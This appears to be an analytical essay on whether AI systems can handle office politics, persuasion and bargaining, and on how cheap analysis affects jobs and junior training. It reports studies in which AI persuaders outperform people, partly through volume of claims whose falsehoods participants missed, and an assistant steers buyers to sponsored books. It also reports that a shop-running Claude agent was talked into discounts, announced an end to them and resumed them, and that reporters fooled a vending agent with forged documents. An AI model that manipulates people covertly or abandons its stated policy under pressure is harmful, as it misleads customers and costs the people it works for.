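The furniture company could use an AI system to persuade the southern manager to share what he knows, or to bargain with him over the price. The best-known tests of AI at work measure deliverables, so they give little indication of whether it would succeed.

### What the best-known scores leave out

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents do freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. A year later, Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest public model, succeeded on 41.3 percent, according to the company's page *Claude Fable 5.2*. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had succeeded on 17.9 percent.

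METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. This time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

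A freelance project of this kind begins with a brief and ends with a file. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that depends on dealing with a client or a team, such as tutoring or project management. So no colleague wants the project to fail, and its aim stays the same throughout. The sales director, by contrast, may start the merger to save rent and decide halfway through that the southern customers matter more. Someone can also judge at the end whether the freelance work was good, which may never be possible for the merger. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also acknowledges that its tasks are much "cleaner" than paid work, and reports that agents did worse on messier tasks and when graders judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic score.

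A time horizon at 50 percent success also means less when the task involves people. An agent that writes a working program half the time can try four times, test each program and keep one that works. If the attempts are independent, at least one will work 94 percent of the time. The agent can't retry this way when it has to persuade the head of finance, because he will remember the first attempt when he hears the second.

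*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares the task lengths that general benchmark scores would predict for each model with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own use. At 80 percent success, the prediction was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from converting one kind of score into another. Naam blames the messiness of real work, which includes old code as well as dealing with colleagues.

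### Persuading strangers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct persuasion contest between AI and skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. They were not told which kind of partner they had. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

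| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 56 | Chose the topics; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
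| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | Two 4-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. Debaters wrote replies of about 54 words and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at about the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37. Across people and AI systems, the number of checkable claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants were very poor at noticing when a partner's claims were false.

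Claude Opus 4.6 also outperformed professional fundraisers. In a further experiment, it competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

When participants rated the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. This may not matter to a manager who needs a single approval, but it will to one who needs the head of finance to keep supporting a merger for two years.

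In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people picked a book. They picked a sponsored one 22 percent of the time when they used search results and 61 percent of the time when an AI assistant was trying to sell the sponsored books. Choosing at random would have led them to a sponsored book 20 percent of the time.

These people had little to lose by agreeing and could do nothing to the persuader beyond ending the chat. They were also strangers to the persuader, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. The chat software blocked copying and pasting, so participants couldn't easily check a doubtful claim with another AI system, as the head of finance could.

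Office politics also differs from these chats because people may have more to lose. The southern manager may accept every figure in the case for the merger and still oppose it because he would lose his office, and thirty-seven good claims about rent don't change that. Such claims would probably do more in a first email to a supplier, or with a board member who has no strong view.

### Bargaining with people who can say no

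Bargaining comes closer to the southern manager's situation, since each side wants something the other would rather keep. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) put 2,234 Americans into groups of three to divide 12 points a round. One round, chosen at random, counted for real money. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. All the players were people, but the screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", and players could not see their own label.

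In mixed groups, players labeled as AI earned 72.5 pence a round on average and those labeled as human earned 87.9 pence, so the AI label cost players about 18 percent. A player facing one opponent of each kind typically opened by offering the "human" about 3.3 of the 12 points and the "AI" about 2.5. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, women earned less than men mostly because other players left them out of deals. Here, most of the gap arose because players labeled as AI got smaller shares of the deals that included them.

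These opponents had their own interests, and they could remember earlier rounds because the groups stayed together for all ten. A player who received a stingy offer could punish it by dealing with the third player next time. That did little to help, since the gap showed no clear change over the ten rounds. Describing the AI in the instructions as independent or as acting for a person also made little difference.

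No AI took part in the experiment, so it can't show how well AI bargains, but it does suggest how much better than a person an AI negotiator might have to be. If the furniture company sent one to renegotiate its leases and the landlords treated it as these players did, it would have to win about 21 percent more than a person given the same treatment (87.9 ÷ 72.5 = 1.21) to match a human negotiator. But a landlord with one empty building and one interested tenant may be less choosy than a player with two partners to pick from.

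For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which entrants wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. Agents with a warm manner did better on all the main measures, as negotiation research on people would suggest, and dominant agents were especially good at claiming a large share for themselves. But the agents had only the interests that their scenarios gave them, and they didn't have to justify a bad deal to anyone afterward.

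*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether people respond to warmth or dominance from an AI as they would from a person. It suggests using cheap negotiations between AI agents to identify promising approaches, then correcting the results with fewer negotiations involving people. That seems sensible for haggling over a price, but it would help less with the southern manager, whose reaction depends on what the director promised somebody last spring.

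### Simulated colleagues and real customers

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu et al., 2024) also tested whether agents could get what they needed from colleagues. It simulated a software firm with 175 tasks, internal websites, and a chat system on which a language model played the staff. In the initial results, the best agent completed 24 percent of the tasks. Some failures involved dealing with colleagues. One agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, received a name, and then treated the task as finished without contacting that person. Another couldn't find the right person on the chat system, so it gave another user that person's name.

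*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang et al., 2025) simulated sales and customer service work. Leading agents succeeded about 58 percent of the time when the request contained everything they needed, but only about 35 percent when they had to ask for missing details over several messages. These scores are old for this field. On AutomationBench, a newer test of business workflows, Anthropic lists 31.4 percent for Fable 5.1, 51.4 percent for Fable 5.2 and 53.9 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Better models could plausibly fix failures such as forgetting to message a colleague.

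However, simulated colleagues are easier to deal with than real ones. Those in the software firm did not fear for their jobs and, like the employees in Zuin's simulated companies, they answered when an agent asked the right question.

A real business is a harsher test because customers can take advantage of it. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where it chose the stock, set prices and answered customers over the staff messaging system. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that staff persuaded the model to give them discount codes and free goods. The model also gave Anthropic employees 25 percent off, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, it announced an end to discounts but was offering them again within days. The shop's net worth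 fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

The shop mostly stopped losing money in a later phase, which used newer models and a second AI agent as chief executive. But when The Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its newsroom, described in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine. It Lost Hundreds of Dollars.* (2025), reporters persuaded the AI running it to give its stock away. They also forged documents purporting to show that the board had suspended the chief executive agent.

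The reporters worked together, remembered what had succeeded before and controlled the information the agent received, as the southern manager might. They were also playing for fun, and most customers wouldn't go as far as forging a board resolution. Models have improved so much since then that the losses are weak evidence of what an agent could do in December 2026.

Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests. Models from the same company were very good at persuading strangers in Hackenburg's experiments, so a system that persuades well evidently doesn't always resist persuasion well. A manager's deputy needs to do both, but most experiments on AI and persuasion test only the ability to persuade.

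### How much of the steering is coordination

An AI company's own engineering is a good place to study coordination because AI already does much of the production there. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI research as a whole, although AI wrote most of Google's production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

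Not all of the 88 percent should count as coordination. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up a search page. She may have to supply knowledge, such as what "fast enough" means or that an old system breaks if anyone touches it. She may correct the agent's work by fixing a bug it introduced. If the team that owns the old system wants the change to wait until January, and she agrees on a date with them, she is coordinating. All three would count as a person steering or contributing, and so would a one-line comment.

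We could separate them by following the share through several generations of models. The part that comes from fixing mistakes should shrink as models improve, even if nobody reorganises the company. The part that comes from agreeing dates and priorities with other teams should shrink much more slowly, unless those teams hand the choices to agents too. If the share, now 88 percent, stayed near 80 after the next two models, that would be stronger evidence that it reflects coordination than if it fell to 40.

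Agents already coordinate with one another quite well. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to direct hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents, which are AI agents that each do part of a job. This is some evidence that AI can fit many people's work together, at least where the difficulty is the number of pieces. An agent could probably work out that personnel must issue new contracts before IT joins the customer databases, and then check every day that nobody had started early. But subagents share a goal, have no budgets to defend, and don't resent how the lead agent divides the work.

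### Why it is harder to train a model for this

Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, software scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the speed-up in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check an answer, and cautions that it may be less general than it looks. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to become clear, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of them useful.

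Feedback in office politics is slow and scarce. Suppose the southern manager takes bad news well 80 percent of the time by phone and 70 percent of the time by email. A developer would need about 290 attempts with each method, or 580 in total, to have a good chance of telling this difference from luck. A computer can run that many tests of a program in a morning, but the furniture company has records of only 400 occasions when anyone gave him bad news, and he may have changed over the years it took to collect them.

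Much of the feedback is also private. The southern manager might nod along in a meeting and then phone the head of finance to object, so a conversation can look successful even though it created opposition.

Even if everybody spoke freely, they would disagree about the score. The director would rate a meeting highly if the merger went forward, and the southern manager would do so if it stalled. Training the system on the director's ratings would make it good at serving the director, and the staff would learn to treat it that way.

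This explanation is good but has limits. Persuading strangers does produce a quick score, because researchers can ask for their opinions before and after a chat. Hackenburg and colleagues are withholding most of their transcripts partly because somebody could use them to train more persuasive models. Bargaining games also have scores, and AI agents can play one another thousands of times a day. A chain with 2,000 shops has the same argument about Christmas shifts 2,000 times a year, which gives AI systems plenty of examples to learn from.

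Progress can also spread beyond the tasks that software can score. Software can't easily check whether a freelance design is as good as a professional's, yet the best result on the Remote Labor Index, which includes such work, rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year. Kinniment and colleagues also found models improving on METR's hard-to-score tasks. If skill at coding makes models better at design, it may also make them somewhat better at dealing with a head of finance. Still, reviewers will probably agree more often about whether a design is good than managers will about whether a merger succeeded.

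### The setting nobody has tested

The persuasion experiments are the strongest evidence against the claim that politics is beyond AI. Lobbying consists largely of persuading people, and the AI systems did that better than canvassers who had held thousands of conversations. The case that politics will resist automation therefore has to rest on something the experiments left out, such as long relationships or the power to grant favours. These omissions matter, but they support a narrower claim than saying that machines lack social skill.

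The newsroom reporters worked hard against an agent, but only over snacks and for a few weeks. Godazgar's players had money at stake and could punish their partners, but they faced no AI. None of the experiments put an AI system inside an organisation for months, among colleagues who knew it, wanted different things and could make its work harder later.

A large retailer planning to merge 60 pairs of branches could run that test. It could choose 30 pairs at random and have an AI system try to get the two branches in each pair to agree on staff, stock and dates. Managers would do the same for the other 30, and the same director would sign off every plan. A year later, the retailer could compare how many mergers had finished on time, how many staff had left and how many customers had stayed. With 30 pairs in each group, the test would reliably detect only a large difference, such as half of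 the mergers finishing on time in one group and five in six in the other. It would also have to last long enough for branch managers to learn how the system behaves and tell each other, as the reporters did.

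## What happens to jobs when analysis becomes cheap

Even if no AI system ever learns to handle the southern manager, the analyst who handles him now could lose her job. Once analysis takes a fraction of the time, the company may need only one analyst instead of two.

Engineers have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speed-up when only part of a process gets faster:

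speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Say the analyst works 40 hours a week, 24 of them on analysis and 16 on meetings, asking around and arranging who does what. Then p is 0.6. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the 24 hours shrink to 2.4. The other 16 hours don't change, so the same work takes 18.4 hours instead of 40, a speed-up of about 2.2 times.

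Making analysis even faster soon saves little time. At 100 times the old speed, the week's work takes 16.2 hours, and even instant analysis would leave 16. Those 16 hours are the bottleneck, limiting the overall speed-up to 2.5 times. If the company halved them and left the analysis at ten times its old speed, the work would take 10.4 hours, a speed-up of about 3.8 times. By this point, a company gains more from reaching agreement faster than from buying a better model.

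### Fewer staff or more clients

A team of ten such analysts does 400 hours of work a week. If the company wants no more analysis than before, AI cuts that to 184 hours, which five people can do. Half the jobs disappear, although AI has taken over none of the meetings. The cut may go further, because a team of five has far fewer pairs of colleagues to keep aligned.

If demand for the team's work instead grows by a factor of 2.2, all ten analysts keep their jobs, but each now spends about 35 hours a week on meetings and arrangements and 5 on analysis.

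The economist Alex Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that the outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose the ten analysts work for a consulting firm that cuts its prices by 54 percent, in line with the hours saved. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy so much more that the firm needs about 15 analysts. With an elasticity of 1 it still needs ten, and with an elasticity of 0.5 it needs about seven.

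Demand for analysts is probably less elastic inside a company than at a consulting firm. When analysis gets cheaper, a consulting firm can look for new clients, but the furniture company still has only two sales offices to merge.

Demand did seem to rise at PolicyFly, which sells software that insurers use to issue policies, after the company lowered its up-front price. Its chief executive, Cory Crosland, said in a New York Times interview from April 2026, which appeared in Malaysia in The Star's *That meeting you hate may keep AI from stealing your job*, that AI had reduced the time and staff needed to set up each new customer. Over six months, the company went from 20 employees to 28, and only two of the new hires were software engineers. Crosland doubted that he could automate much more of the process soon, because customers want a person to reassure them, and at the bigger ones several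 departments have to agree.

Dan Sirk is the chief marketing officer of two companies. Building a custom website used to take him and a team of contractors three to six months, and he now does it alone in about a month. Drafting a messaging strategy used to take a week and recently took less than eight hours. He plans to add a third company but thinks three is his limit. He already attends about ten meetings a week, and a third company would add about five more. He said that with a fourth, meetings would fill almost the whole working week.

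Sirk's meetings protect his job, but not the jobs of the contractors who used to build the websites. Three companies will soon share one head of marketing, but some of them might never have hired a full-time executive, so it is hard to say how many jobs Sirk's arrangement replaces.

The reporter chose these people, and executives whose companies are growing may be more eager to talk. The interviews illustrate how the bottleneck works in practice, but they can't show whether PolicyFly's growth is typical.

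### When each task multiplies the others

In the calculation above, the analyst spends the same 16 hours on meetings and arrangements however much time she has. She might instead use the time she saves to handle them better. The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, suits jobs in which this matters. In the model, the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so one serious failure can ruin the whole product. For example, a flawless report on the merger is worth little if nobody will act on it.

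Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this model to AI. Suppose the analyst's job has four tasks: collecting figures, building the spreadsheet, winning people over, and arranging who does what. She spends ten hours a week on each. The quality of each task is proportional to the time she spends on it, and ten hours gives a score of 1. Her output is the product of the four scores, 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.

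If software takes over the first two tasks at the same quality, she has 20 hours for each of the others. Their quality rises to 2, and output rises to 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. Even if the software did its two tasks only half as well as she had, output would stay the same, since 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 1. Because of this effect, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism, pay can rise when a firm automates part of a job.

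It also means that companies may automate several tasks at once or none. With software as good as the analyst, automating one task raises output from 1 to about 2.4, and automating a second raises it to 4. If the software costs the equivalent of 1.45 units of output per task, a company loses slightly by automating one task but gains by automating both. A company could therefore change nothing for years while the software improves, then automate several tasks at once.

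The analyst's value depends on what the software could do without her. The next table assumes that the software becomes equally good at all four tasks, including winning people over, and ignores its cost. When they work together, the best arrangement is for her to spend all 40 hours on one task and leave the other three to the software.

| Quality of the software on each task | Output with the analyst | Output of the software alone | What the analyst adds |
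|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| 4 | 256 | 256 | 0 |

Her contribution grows ninefold and then disappears. A reader who commented on Imas's essay drew the same lesson, that workers in such jobs may become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value. So if employers start paying more for people who can persuade and coordinate, that is weak evidence that those skills are safe, because pay would rise both in the early rows of this table and in a world where software never learned to persuade anybody.

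The model probably exaggerates the benefit of focus, because in it, quality rises with time without limit. Twenty hours with the southern manager may not do twice as much to win him over as ten, and might annoy him. If extra time doesn't improve the remaining tasks, the bottleneck formula is the better guide, and the company will use the saved hours to take on more projects or cut staff.

Economists often estimate how exposed a job is to AI by counting the tasks that AI could do or speed up. Gans and Goldfarb argue that when a job's tasks depend on one another, such counts overstate how many people will lose their jobs. Imas compares a management consultant, who has seven or eight connected tasks, with a long-haul truck driver, whose job is mostly driving. The consultant is more exposed by this measure, but the driver's job may be at greater risk.

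Imas's reasoning is less comforting for consultants in the long run. Suppose it costs $10 million to automate a task. The firm saves little if 19 other tasks in the job still need a person, but it saves the whole wage if that task is the last one left. As AI takes over the analysis, dealing with stakeholders gets closer to being the last task, and firms have more reason to automate it or reorganise so they don't need it.

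### Why a firm may give AI the steps that people do better

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps and allows a firm to give AI several consecutive steps, called a chain. In the cheapest arrangement, AI may do some steps in the chain that people do better.

Suppose AI handles every step of the merger report except asking the northern office how it records sales. A person can do that for £20, and AI can do it for £30 once the company allows for its mistakes. If passing the work to a person and back costs another £25, the person costs £45 in total, so the company will use AI. If the question came at the beginning or end of the job and needed no handover, the person would be cheaper.

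Demirer and colleagues find that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring steps, as their model predicts. But neighbouring steps tend to be similar, which could explain part of the pattern.

Quicker handovers between people could also cause the unbundling that worries Garicano. In the model from *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, AI can redraw jobs this way without automating any task. If a system can brief somebody on a merger in five minutes, a company could have one skilled negotiator handle the difficult managers in ten mergers. People would still do all the negotiating, but most of the analysts who used to do some of it would no longer do any. The company would also lose any benefit it got from the southern manager's trust in his own analyst.

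### What happened when computers took over calculation

Computers made one kind of analysis cheap long before language models. The economist David Deming found in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017) that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the American labour force between 1980 and 2012. Jobs that required a lot of mathematics but less social interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Employment and wage growth was especially strong in jobs that required a lot of both.

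Deming explains this with a model in which colleagues trade tasks so that each does what they are relatively good at. Trading takes effort, and social skills reduce that effort. For example, one analyst may build spreadsheets quickly while another knows the southern manager well. They gain by swapping work only if explaining it takes less time than the swap saves.

This fits the bottleneck account, since the part of work that computers couldn't speed up took a larger share of jobs. But the period ends in 2012, when no software could hold a conversation or draft a tactful email, so it may be a poor guide to what happens once software can do these things.

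Some people in The Star's article thought AI was strengthening the older trend. A data scientist at a software company said its job interviews used to consist mostly of coding questions and now focus on whether candidates can spot good ideas and persuade colleagues to back them. Mark Ozaki, a director at the consulting firm KPMG, sometimes used to depend on skilled coders but no longer does, and he wants people "who have their phone glued to their head".

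### What workers did with the hours they saved

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) provides the best experimental evidence on how AI changes the working week. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft had 66 large firms randomly choose which of 7,137 workers would get Copilot, an AI assistant inside the programs they already used for email, documents and video meetings. The researchers tracked what people did in those programs for six months, without seeing the content.

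Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks cut this by 3.6 hours, or 31 percent. They answered about as many conversations as before and gained nearly four hours a week of uninterrupted time. Many workers with access used it less often, so the average saving for everyone offered Copilot was 1.3 hours a week.

Time in video meetings, about five hours a week, didn't change significantly, although people used Copilot most in meetings. The number of documents people completed as main author didn't change significantly either. The clearest other change was that people finished documents written with colleagues about three days sooner.

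Dillon and colleagues considered two explanations. Copilot might have made meetings more useful, so people held more of them and used up the time saved. Or people might have changed only what they could change alone, such as how they organised their inboxes, because shortening a weekly meeting takes everybody's agreement. They favour the second explanation because the kinds of meetings people attended barely changed either.

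By the bottleneck formula, even a regular user who put all 3.6 hours to good use would gain a speed-up of only 1.1 in a 40-hour week. But the tool was an early one, and its makers ran the study. The median worker had just one close colleague with access. Workers with more such colleagues didn't change their meetings either, but on average only 37 percent of their close colleagues had Copilot. A company that gave everyone a 2026 model and told them to cancel half their meetings might get a very different result.

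Copilot use also depended heavily on the employer. On average, workers used it in 6 percent of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and in 75 percent at the firm with the highest. A worker's firm predicted use much better than their industry or earlier work patterns did.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

If companies need fewer people to do analysis, the people they usually hire for it should notice first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees up to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could help with, and compare employment across the groups since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

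They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups, while it grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

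Employment of young workers fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms dismissed them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. The declines in employment were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or grew where people mainly work through tasks with AI.

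Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge more easily than tacit knowledge, which experienced staff have more of. To test this, they scored each occupation on both. The codified score depends mainly on how much formal education the job requires, and also on subjects and activities that people learn formally, such as mathematics, law and analysing data. The tacit score depends on required experience, on-the-job training and skills people learn by doing, such as resolving conflicts and coaching others. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those with high tacit scores.

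These scores are rough. Once Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the codified pattern is no longer statistically significant, though the tacit one holds. Their tacit score also differs from tacit knowledge in Collins's sense. A job may require ten years' experience because its written rules fill many volumes. And because resolving conflicts counts towards the score, it doesn't distinguish what workers know from how well they handle people.

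It is also unclear how much of the 19 percent is due to AI. The most exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT existed. By November 2022 they had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to the least exposed ones, so the later decline isn't just the end of the boom. Adjusting for interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022, makes almost no difference, but adjusting for education cuts the fall in young workers' employment in the most exposed group, relative to the least exposed, from about 18 percentage points to about 9. Education could be a separate cause, or it could be how AI has its effect, if AI mostly replaces what universities teach.

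According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the fullest set of controls, and earlier falls probably had other causes. The November 2025 version of the paper reported a 16 percent relative decline after adjusting for what was happening at each firm. The current headline figure of 19 percent is a simpler comparison without that adjustment, and the adjusted estimates now depend more on modelling choices.

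The pattern is also much weaker outside ADP's clients. In a national Census Bureau survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was about 2 percentage points, which could be chance, compared with 13 in the payroll data. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the discrepancy is mostly in education, health care and public administration.

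Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey to look for an effect on unemployment in June, July and August 2026. They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking made the rate for recent graduates nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either.

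Both findings could be right. A graduate who can't get a job in customer service or software may take one in a less exposed occupation, which would reduce employment in the exposed occupations without adding to unemployment. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll sample fell by about 2 percent, far short of Amodei's forecast, but a shift between occupations could still change which work young people learn to do.

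### How juniors would learn what nobody writes down

Junior staff have usually learned an organisation's unwritten knowledge while doing its routine analysis. The merger analyst found out about the northern office's renewals because figures in the spreadsheet she was building looked odd and she rang someone to ask. If software builds the spreadsheet, she may never have a reason to ring. 冷眸 (2026) makes the same argument in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, a Chinese commentary on the payroll study, which argues that newcomers developed judgement through low-risk tasks such as searches, first drafts and spreadsheets, and that employers notice AI can do these tasks but forget that people need the practice.

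The routine work also paid for the training. Suppose a junior analyst costs £50,000 a year and produces analysis worth £40,000. The firm spends a net £10,000 a year on someone who will later know its customers and managers. If AI can do the same analysis for £5,000, the junior's work is worth only that much, and the net cost rises to £45,000 a year. If half of the juniors leave after three years, each one who stays has cost the firm £270,000, compared with £60,000 before. Each firm would do better to hire experienced people from competitors, but its competitors have the same incentive.

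The support workers learned their job faster with an AI assistant, which is some evidence that AI can teach beginners, but they were still answering customers themselves. Beginners get more useful practice from an assistant that suggests replies than from a system that handles the whole chat, and the payroll declines are concentrated where AI does the task for people.

Firms could also start juniors on different work. Several of PolicyFly's recent hires are younger employees who help customers set up or use its software. They deal with clients without first spending two years on spreadsheets, and may learn sooner what clients want. The furniture company could send its new analyst to the meetings about the merger and let her ask questions. Training her this way would cost more than training analysts used to, because she would not produce anything the company needed while she learned.

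None of these studies measures whether juniors hired since 2023 know less about how their organisations work than earlier recruits did at the same stage. The payroll records show only how many were hired. A firm with several offices could find out by having juniors in some offices write their own first drafts while juniors in the others correct AI's drafts. After two years, it could give both groups a file with a hidden error, such as renewals recorded as new sales, and see who asked about it.

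Any damage to the supply of experienced staff will take longer to appear. A junior whom a firm would have hired in 2023 wouldn't have had ten years' experience until 2033. Until then, a firm that has stopped hiring juniors can look as well run as one that hasn't, because its senior staff still know whom to call.
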